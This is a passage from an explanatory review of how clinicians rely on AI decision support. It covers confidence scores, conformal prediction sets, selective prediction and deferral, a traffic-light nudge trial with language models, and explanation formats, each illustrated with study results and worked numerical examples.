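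Physicians may find this kind of learning harder. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment, and then saw the outcome. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers had not told them whether the system had been validated, and suggest that participants probably assumed it was validated and error-free.

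### What happens when the scores are accurate

Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, people have to use it well. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this outside medicine. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant the aid was 90% and 60% accurate, and it was set to be right exactly that often.

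| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions only | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" missions only | 91% | 64% |

The labels made no overall difference, even though the students paid attention to them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students took longer to decide and rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. When it was highly confident, they followed more advice, both correct and wrong. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid but did not improve their ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

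One reason may be that the labels could not help much in this task. The students chose the right vehicle in about 83% of practice missions without the aid. Their results imply they were right on about 82% of the "somewhat confident" missions and 88% of the "highly confident" ones. If they had followed every highly confident recommendation and made the other decisions alone, their overall accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. A confidence display can help more when people clearly outperform the machine on its low-confidence cases.

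Showing a model's confidence helps only if clinicians can judge the cases it is unsure about, and often they can't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence did not lead to better decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that the AI was unsure about. In medicine, a blurred scan or an unusual illness is difficult for both the model and the doctor. If the model gives a low score, the doctor must then rely on their own judgement in a case where it is least reliable.

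There is some reason to think clinicians could still benefit from seeing the model's confidence. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When wrong AI guidance led examiners to abandon a correct decision, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was unstable in 45.8% of these cases. A warning that the AI was unsure might have persuaded them to keep their original answer. But the study didn't test such a warning, and the AI's assessment was stable in more than half of the cases, so a warning based on instability would not have appeared.

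Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning students could see. With a fuller display of how the aid had scored each vehicle, students followed 91% of the correct advice, up from about 86%, which raised their average accuracy. However, they did not reject wrong advice any more often.

### Percentages, words and colours

Clinicians reacted to confidence percentages much as the students did to labels. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) recruited 28 American clinicians involved in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists. The clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with a neural network that was right 81% of the time. Later stages added a probability for each diagnosis, then the tumour's location, and finally which parts of that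 location were more or less certain.

High confidence scores considerably increased clinicians' trust in the AI, but they also led to over-reliance and lowered diagnostic accuracy. When scores were low, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. The extra time suggests that they were checking. This is weak evidence about display design because every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could explain some of the changes. The interface also made agreeing easier than disagreeing, because clinicians rated how far they agreed with the AI's suggestion and had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed.

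No format has a clear advantage over the others. A percentage is the most precise, but the user has to interpret it. Tatasciore and colleagues chose words to save their participants that effort, and acknowledge that people can misread a word if they don't know what range it covers. Colours have the same weakness. The studies they reviewed point in different directions:

- Pilots who saw continually updated confidence information when deciding how to handle ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Many of them, however, adopted a rule of always rejecting low-confidence advice, including when it was right.
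- Alarms with several levels, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better in some studies than alarms that were simply on or off.
- In experiments on judging whether an image had more blue or orange dots, a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 and a percentage all failed to improve how people used the aid.

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is complicated or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as simply right or wrong. It recommends tying uncertainty to the thresholds at which clinicians make decisions. In the tumour-cell task that Rosbach and colleagues studied, for instance, a pathologist needs to know whether the estimate could plausibly fall on the other side of 25%, but the difference between 60% and 70% doesn't affect the decision.

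Reviews of the clinical literature are more positive about confidence displays, but they can't separate the displays' effect from that of other features. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. It lists confidence signals among the features that helped, along with better explanations, transparency and feedback on the system's performance. Three of the 11 studies also reported over-reliance or a related bias.

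### Showing a set of possible diagnoses

Instead of attaching a number to one diagnosis, a system can list every diagnosis that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. In its most common form, it works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. The developer takes a calibration set, for example 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on.
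2. For each patient, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. The developer sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 12% of a clot in the lung, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. To reach 95% coverage, the developer would take the 95th result instead. If that were 0.90, the cutoff would fall to 10% and the list would also include the clot. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that higher coverage requires longer lists, so a good model reaches the target with short ones.

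The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, but it guarantees coverage only on average across patients, not for each kind of patient. If 4% of patients have a clot in the lung, a system could leave the clot off the list for every one of them and still reach 95% coverage. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble those in the calibration set, so a change in prevalence can break it, just as it breaks ordinary calibration.

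Small calibration sets cause a further problem. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may calibrate with too few patients because the guarantee holds for any sample size. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. With 19 patients and a target of 90%, about one developer in 12 would get true coverage below 80%. With 999 patients, true coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

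It is also unclear how a doctor should use the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that when several diagnoses fit the evidence, a set may convey this better than a single prediction. But it argues that the best way to act on a set is "underdefined", and that researchers lack a clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other displays. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can weigh how likely each diagnosis is against how dangerous it would be to miss. A 12% chance of a clot may well justify a scan, but the 90% list leaves the clot out and doesn't show how much more likely pneumonia is than heart failure.

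A list of possible diagnoses might reduce commission errors, because the doctor has to choose between the options and can't just accept one. It could also cause omission errors if doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. A developer who wants to use conformal sets should test for both effects with cases in which the correct diagnosis is missing from the list.

### When a language model states its confidence

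A language model can state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on medical image questions, calls this the most practical way to get a confidence estimate because it needs no access to the model's internal workings and anyone can understand the result. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the paper notes that such numbers are poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further.

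*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several ways of prompting models for their confidence in answers about medical images, and none consistently improved calibration. Asking the model to reason step by step had little or no benefit, and most other changes to the prompt didn't help or made calibration worse. The main exception was a group of prompts that used several candidate answers.

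Sampling gave better calibration than stated confidence. The developer asks the model the same question many times and measures how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are "pneumonia", the confidence is 70%. Sampling takes more computing time, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. These results are averages over the study's models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they may not hold for the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

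Training can help because developers can penalise a model for misplaced confidence. One approach in *Just how sure are you?* uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question. If it always states 90%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. If it always states 60%, the penalty falls to 0.24, the lowest it can be. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the stated confidence towards the true accuracy. The paper reports that, as of June 2026, no earlier work was known to have applied calibration training to medical models that read both images and text.

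Even a well-calibrated confidence score is hard to interpret when it describes a long answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct. If a treatment plan names the right drug at the wrong dose, it isn't obvious what "80% confident" should mean. A confidence score for each claim would be more useful, but the doctor would have more to read.

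Confidence should also change during a consultation. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier medical benchmarks for giving the model all the information at once. Chest pain has many possible causes, so a model that is 90% sure of a diagnosis before the ECG and blood tests is too confident, even if its guess turns out to be right. Developers who test calibration only on complete written cases would not discover this early overconfidence.

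Language models also express doubt in ordinary words, and the wording may matter. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's output, but no more accurate. But in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced agreement with wrong answers and raised accuracy, while impersonal phrases had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A developer can't assume that cautious language will help, especially if the model uses the same wording in every answer.

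### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test with physicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw a "nudge" made up of two cues.

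One cue was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. To produce the rating, the researchers asked three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) how confident they were in the recommendation and averaged the answers. The trial's registration gives the rules for the colours:

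| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 85% and 70% would average about 82% and produce a red light. The light turned green only if all three models gave 100%, and even then the usual safety warning stayed on the screen. These strict rules make false reassurance less likely, but most sound recommendations could appear in orange as a result.

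Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped, although the interval includes a very small benefit. By comparison, physicians given flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial scored 14 points lower than those given sound advice, but that trial used a different model.

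The abstract reports only this overall difference, without separate results for flawed and sound cases, so it is unclear whether the nudge helped physicians reject wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. If physicians thought more carefully about every case, scores may have risen by 7.6 points on both kinds. Scores could also have risen by 20 points on flawed cases and fallen by 5 points on sound ones, which would give nearly the same average but mean that the nudge also caused some under-reliance. The registration lists the effect under different colours as a secondary question, and results on that question could help show where the gain came from.

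The trial also can't show which cue worked, because every physician in the nudge group saw both. The accuracy line requires almost no extra computation, while the traffic light requires three extra model queries for each recommendation. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups: no cue, the accuracy line alone, the light alone, and both. A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would show whether even an uninformative bright signal makes physicians more careful.

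### When the rating models share the error

The traffic light depends on at least some of the rating models detecting an error. Using several models reduces the effect of one model's overconfidence, but it helps much less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of three rating models misses 30% of the advice model's errors. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose 20% of the errors come from something all the models share, such as an outdated guideline that appears throughout their training data, and the rating models always miss these errors. Each rating model could still miss 30% of errors overall, but the share missed by all three would rise from 2.7% to about 20%.

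For these errors, the light could be worse than no light. Green would suggest that three systems had checked the advice, when they had only repeated the same error. Students in the vehicle experiment rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was highly confident, and physicians may well react the same way to a green light.

The nudge trial probably underestimates this problem. The researchers added the errors to the advice, so a rating model that would have answered the case correctly could notice that something was wrong. This applied even to GPT-5.1, which both gave the advice and was one of the three rating models, because the mistakes were not its own. In ordinary use, the advice model would make the errors itself, and other models trained on similar text might find them just as convincing.

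Before relying on a traffic light, a developer can collect several hundred mistakes that the advice model made without tampering, have the rating models assess them, and count how many get each colour. The share rated green or orange estimates how often the light would falsely reassure clinicians about a mistake. The developer should also test correct recommendations, because if most of those are rated red or orange too, clinicians will soon learn to ignore the colours.

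## Should the system withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong?

When a system shows confidence scores, the doctor decides what to do with a doubtful prediction. With selective prediction, the developer decides in advance, and the system shows only the predictions that are probably right and withholds the rest. Withholding a prediction keeps it from misleading the doctor but also removes any help it could have given, and the missing prediction may still affect what the doctor does.

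### How selective prediction works

The idea is much older than modern AI. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. The system estimates the chance that each prediction is wrong. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, the prediction "pneumonia" has a 10% chance of being wrong.
2. The developer chooses the highest acceptable chance of error, using patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on.
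3. For each new patient, the system shows the prediction if its chance of error is within that limit and otherwise withholds it, usually with a short message.

Two measures describe the result, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system shows, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = predictions shown ÷ all predictions

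selective risk = wrong predictions shown ÷ predictions shown

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. The chance of error is 2% for 500 of them, 10% for 300, and 35% for 200.

| Highest chance of error allowed | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong predictions withheld | Correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 70 | 130 |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 100 | 400 |

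With a limit of 10%, the system hides most of the errors, but 65% of the predictions it hides are correct. Lowering the limit to 2% hides another 30 errors, but also another 270 correct predictions.

A developer can set the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the first approach with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the model's top five labels would omit the correct one for at most 2% of the images it labelled. The model had to leave more than 40% of the images unlabelled to achieve this.

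Selective prediction works only if the system's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence predictions. Temperature scaling doesn't help with yes-or-no predictions, because at a given coverage the system still withholds the same ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models that read images and text, cites recent evidence that models rarely abstain when it matters clinically. It also cites a study in which uneven calibration made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the overall calibration error looked small. If a model is overconfident only about a rare lung disease, clinicians will still see its wrong predictions about that disease. Developers should therefore calculate coverage and selective risk separately for each condition.

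### Learning to defer

Selective prediction withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong, regardless of whether the clinician is likely to do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from learning to defer, which explicitly models the performance of the human who takes over.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model and a rule for handing over cases together. For each past patient, the training data include the test results, the true diagnosis and the diagnosis that a clinician made. The goal is to minimise the errors of the whole system:

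system error = share of cases the model keeps and gets wrong + share of cases it hands over and the clinician gets wrong

The best rule is to hand a case to the clinician whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose the model gives each of two patients a 70% chance of pneumonia. The first has a typical history, and clinicians diagnose such patients correctly 90% of the time. The second has an unusual X-ray, and clinicians diagnose such patients correctly only 60% of the time. The system should hand over the first patient and diagnose the second, whereas selective prediction would treat them the same way because the model's confidence is the same for both.

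To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add a "hand over" output to the model beside the possible diagnoses. They then train it to minimise this loss:

loss = −log p(true diagnosis) − *c* × log p(hand over)

Here *c* is 1 if the clinician diagnosed the patient correctly and 0 if not, so the model learns to hand over the kinds of cases that clinicians get right. With ideal training, the outputs for the patient with the typical history would be 47% for "hand over" and 37% for pneumonia, so the clinician would take the case. For the patient with the unusual X-ray, the outputs would be 38% and 44%, so the model would diagnose pneumonia.

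A developer could instead train the most accurate model possible and add a hand-over rule afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every patient. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A model trained on everyone does badly on both groups, while a model trained together with the rule can fit only the smaller group because the expert handles the larger one. Their test on chest X-rays used simulated experts, so it is weak evidence about real radiologists.

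In some systems, either the model or the clinician decides each case alone. With decision support, the clinician makes every decision and the prediction only influences it, so the developer needs to know whether the clinician is more likely to be right with the prediction or without it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems based on this comparison, including one that adapted its rule to each person's strengths.

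A developer can also train the model itself for the combined accuracy of clinician and AI. Suppose model A is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, but its errors are convincing and clinicians catch only 2 of them. Model B is wrong in 12 cases, but clinicians catch 8. If clinicians accept all the correct predictions, 8 errors remain with model A and 4 with model B. Training for combined accuracy would therefore favour model B, whereas ordinary training would favour model A. The data for this kind of training are hard to get, because hospital records show what clinicians decided without the new system, not how they would respond to its predictions.

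### Hiding the predictions that mislead clinicians

In a study published in 2023, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, in 200 MRI cases. The clinicians read every case twice, two weeks apart, once with a neural network's diagnosis and once without it. The order of the two readings was random.

The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 readings with AI, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and caused 132 negative consultations, in which a correct diagnosis became a wrong one. These were only 1.7% of readings but 45.5% of the remaining mistakes. When the AI was wrong about a case that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician gave a wrong answer about 24% of the time. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

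The researchers had shown the AI's confidence on the screen, with a colour, and had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Even so, when the stated confidence was only 25%, wrong AI diagnoses did more harm than correct ones did good. This is a reason to consider withholding such predictions instead of labelling them.

To choose which predictions to hide, Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how likely the AI was to correct or mislead a clinician, based on the AI's output, the clinician's specialty and training, and the difficulty of the scan. When the AI's estimated chance of a tear was between about 10% and 88%, it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one, so they proposed hiding every diagnosis in that range. The range was lower for sports-medicine experts, from about 3% to 79%.

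| 8,000 readings with AI | All diagnoses shown | Doubtful diagnoses hidden (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Negative consultations | 132 | 77 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

The rule would hide the AI's diagnosis for only 16 of the 200 scans and prevent 41.7% of negative consultations. It would reduce total mistakes by only 8.6%, or 25 mistakes in 8,000 readings. The remaining 77 negative consultations came from confident diagnoses, which a rule based on uncertainty can't catch. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the range and estimated its benefit using the same readings.

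No clinician saw a screen with the diagnosis withheld. The researchers estimated the effect using each clinician's unaided answers for the 16 scans. They therefore assumed that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld its diagnosis will behave exactly like one who has no AI.

### What clinicians do when the system withholds a prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They preregistered their hypotheses, design and analysis. The clinicians judged written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Three common causes are heart failure, pneumonia and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). Because one patient may have several of them at once, or none, the clinicians diagnosed each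 condition separately and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI was a working model, based on the team's 2022 design, that scored each disease from 0 to 100 using the chest X-ray and the patient's records. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to selective prediction. In three of the six AI cases, at least one score was likely to be wrong. The selective prediction group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of any such score, but still saw the scores for the other diseases. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the disease.

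The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 scores to withhold. About 10% of the withheld scores were correct, and these were included to imitate the occasional mistakes of a real system. This design tests how clinicians respond to withholding separately from how well a system can find its own errors. It also favors withholding, because a real system would show some wrong predictions and withhold many more correct ones.

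The following results cover only those 28 predictions. Missed treatments (false negatives) are reported as a share of the decisions about patients who had the disease, and unnecessary treatments (false positives) as a share of the decisions about patients who did not.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
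| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. With wrong predictions withheld, clinicians gave unnecessary treatments at almost the same rate as without AI, but still missed significantly more treatments than without it.

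The evidence on missed treatment is less certain than it appears in the table. Withholding almost fully restored diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered primary outcome, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. Every clinician first judged the cases without AI, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Only the comparison between showing and withholding predictions was randomised, and the paper reports no significance test of it.

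Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians might treat too little. Clinicians may take a deferral as a sign that the disease is absent, even after confirming that a deferral doesn't mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may draw their attention to the other diseases. If the system shows a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a doctor may treat the heart failure and give the pneumonia too little thought.

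An exploratory analysis found a different pattern among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment, previous users | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct treatment, new users | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, previous users | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, new users | 30% | 43% | 43% |

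Previous users recovered fully when the system withheld its wrong predictions, while new users continued to miss more treatments. Experience with such tools may have taught previous users what a missing prediction means. But they were also older than new users and more likely to be physicians, rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance. A developer can't assume that clinicians will adapt with use, but it would be worth measuring whether they do.

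### Why simulations can mislead

A simulation of selective prediction needs no new experiment. It combines clinicians' existing answers, using those given with AI where the system would show a prediction and those given without AI where it would withhold one. For the withheld predictions in this study, a simulation would have forecast 62% correct treatment and 31% missed treatment. With the message on the screen, the actual figures were 55% and 42%.

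Errors of this size matter because the simulated benefits are often small. Wang and colleagues' rule would hide the AI's diagnosis in 640 readings (16 scans × 40 clinicians) and prevent 25 mistakes overall. If the missing diagnosis led clinicians to make mistakes in an additional 4% of those readings, the benefit would disappear. Nobody has shown that this would happen with knee scans, which involve one question instead of three, but the simulation can't rule it out.

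### Comparing missed and unnecessary treatment

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed treatment does compared with an unnecessary one. As an illustration, assume that 31% of patients have the disease, which was the frequency of pneumonia in the data that Jabbour and colleagues used to set their model's thresholds. Applying the treatment error rates above to 100 decisions gives these totals:

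| Per 100 decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed treatments | 9.6 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Unnecessary treatments | 27.6 | 38.0 | 28.3 |

Withholding the wrong predictions instead of showing them prevents 9.7 unnecessary treatments and adds 0.3 missed ones. Showing them would be better only if a missed treatment did more than about 31 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. If half the patients had the disease, that threshold would fall to 14 times. These figures could change considerably because they depend on a one-point difference between two uncertain rates of missed treatment. If the true difference were five points, the threshold at the original disease frequency would be about 6 times. In acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous, some doctors might well consider a missed treatment more than six times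 as harmful as an unnecessary one.

On treatment decisions, clinicians made fewer errors of both kinds without AI than with a system that withheld predictions, so by those figures working without AI is better however much harm each kind of error does. For diagnosis, compared with no AI, withholding leads to 2.2 more missed diagnoses and 4.8 fewer false ones per 100 decisions. Withholding is therefore better if a missed diagnosis does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false one.

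But a developer can't remove the AI only from the cases where it is wrong. The choice is between a product that sometimes withholds predictions and no product at all, so the accurate predictions matter too. On the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were correct, clinicians chose the right treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% with every prediction shown and 83% with selective prediction. When the 28 inaccurate predictions are included, overall accuracy is roughly 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively. By this estimate, selective prediction is the best of the three designs, but only if the system detects its own errors almost perfectly.

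### When imperfect advice still helps

Withholding every weak recommendation could also remove a useful prompt to think. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of complex sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system trained on hospital records advised on fluids and on drugs to raise blood pressure. Its advice was often poor. Physicians who always followed its recommended treatment would have made the best choice in only 31.8% of decisions.

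Physicians who saw the poor recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the poor advice lowered their overall performance. Many adjusted the recommendation, for example by choosing a slightly different amount of fluid, and some wrote that it made them reconsider the case. Physicians also showed some over-reliance, because they moved towards the exact treatment the AI recommended by a similar amount whether the advice was good or poor.

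The difference from the respiratory failure study may come from the type of decision. These physicians had 14 to 16 treatment options for each case, so a wrong recommendation could still be close to a good one, whereas a wrong prediction of "no pneumonia" leaves nothing to adjust. Withholding therefore seems better suited to yes-or-no predictions than to treatment plans that a doctor can modify. The sepsis system's advice was also weakest for complex patients, the group clinicians most want help with, so a strict threshold would often leave clinicians without that help.

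### Wording the message

Telling clinicians that the model has deferred can also make them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The model had deferred on every photograph, and its predictions were right only half the time. The researchers varied whether participants saw a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither.

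Participants were right 61.9% of the time with the deferral message alone and 58.4% with neither the message nor the prediction. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy on average, even when the deferral message appeared beside it. When the prediction was wrong and appeared alone, accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. A developer who decides to withhold a prediction should therefore probably hide it completely rather than show it in smaller print or with a label such as "low confidence".

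Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated because they took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study also rated cases as harder when the system withheld predictions, but they did not become more accurate. They had three diseases to consider and could still see scores for some of them, whereas the participants in the wildlife study were non-experts answering a single question.

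The wording of the message can at least address the misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues suspect. "The model defers to you" doesn't make it clear to a busy doctor that pneumonia is still possible. "No pneumonia score for this patient. This does not rule out pneumonia" might be clearer. The message could also give the reason for withholding the score, if there is a known one, so that a doctor can, for example, repeat a blurred X-ray. The interface could also have doctors enter a separate decision for each disease, so that they are less likely to forget the one without a score. These suggestions need testing, since none of the studies compared wordings of the message.

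Withholding some predictions may also change how people treat the ones they see. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people recruited online, who made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. About half used a system that advised selectively. They read that it gave recommendations only when these would be useful, and on two decisions, chosen at random, they saw the message "No advice available". The researchers gave both groups only sound advice.

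On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted it 53.3% of the time if they had used the selective system and 38.2% if they had not. Other participants accepted advice slightly less often if they had used the selective system (68.1% compared with 73.4%). If clinicians react similarly, withholding some predictions could reduce under-reliance among those who are confident in their own judgement.

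But the advice in that experiment was never wrong, so greater acceptance could only help. In a hospital, a doctor who knows that the system hides doubtful predictions may reasonably trust the visible ones more, including high-confidence errors that the threshold misses. In the example at the start of this section, 40 of the 800 predictions still shown with a 10% limit are wrong. A developer needs to measure how often clinicians accept those errors with and without selective prediction, because accepting more of them could cancel the benefit of hiding the other 70.

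## Do explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors?

Selective prediction can't hide a model's confident errors, so clinicians still have to catch those. Many developers try to help by showing an explanation beside each prediction. If a system predicts pneumonia and highlights a patch of the X-ray, the doctor can check whether that patch supports the prediction. In experiments so far, however, explanations have done more to persuade clinicians to accept correct advice than to help them reject wrong advice.

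### What each kind of explanation lets a clinician check

A few models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. For example, a doctor can follow a short decision tree from the test results to the prediction. Most image models are far too complex for this, so developers add a post hoc explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes this as an approximation of how the model reached one prediction. Language models can also write explanations in prose.

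For the hypothetical pneumonia system, the main kinds would look like this:

| Explanation | Example | What the doctor can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A coloured patch over the lower right lung | Whether the model used a relevant part of the image | Whether that part shows pneumonia |
| Feature list | Fever, white cell count and oxygen level, with a bar for the weight of each | Whether these inputs are accurate and relevant | Whether the model lacked an important fact |
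| Step-by-step text | A paragraph that leads from the findings to the diagnosis | Each claim and each inference | Anything the text leaves out |
| Ranked alternatives | Pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung, with a reason for each | Whether another diagnosis on the list fits better | Diagnoses missing from the list |
| Link to source evidence | The blood test or guideline passage behind a claim | Whether the source supports the claim | Whether other evidence contradicts it |

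A heat map gives the doctor the least to check, because it marks the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction but not what the model found there. It may also approximate the model poorly. Hildt describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which researchers applied LIME, a common post hoc method, to three neural networks that analyze brain scans. All three networks were more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor who finds a highlighted region odd can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

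A different weakness of feature lists is that they can only include information the model considered. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A model gave advice on ten written cases, and for the last five it also showed how much each feature had contributed. In one of those five, the model wrongly recommended discharge for a patient who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. The model considered only how severe the COVID-19 was, so its explanation could not reveal a complication of chemotherapy.

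The explanations did not significantly change how much participants trusted or understood the model. Wysocki and colleagues found signs that the explanations reduced automation bias in some participants and increased over-reliance in others by confirming what they already believed. The study had too few participants and seeded errors (only one in each half) to show which effect was larger.

### Why the cost of checking matters

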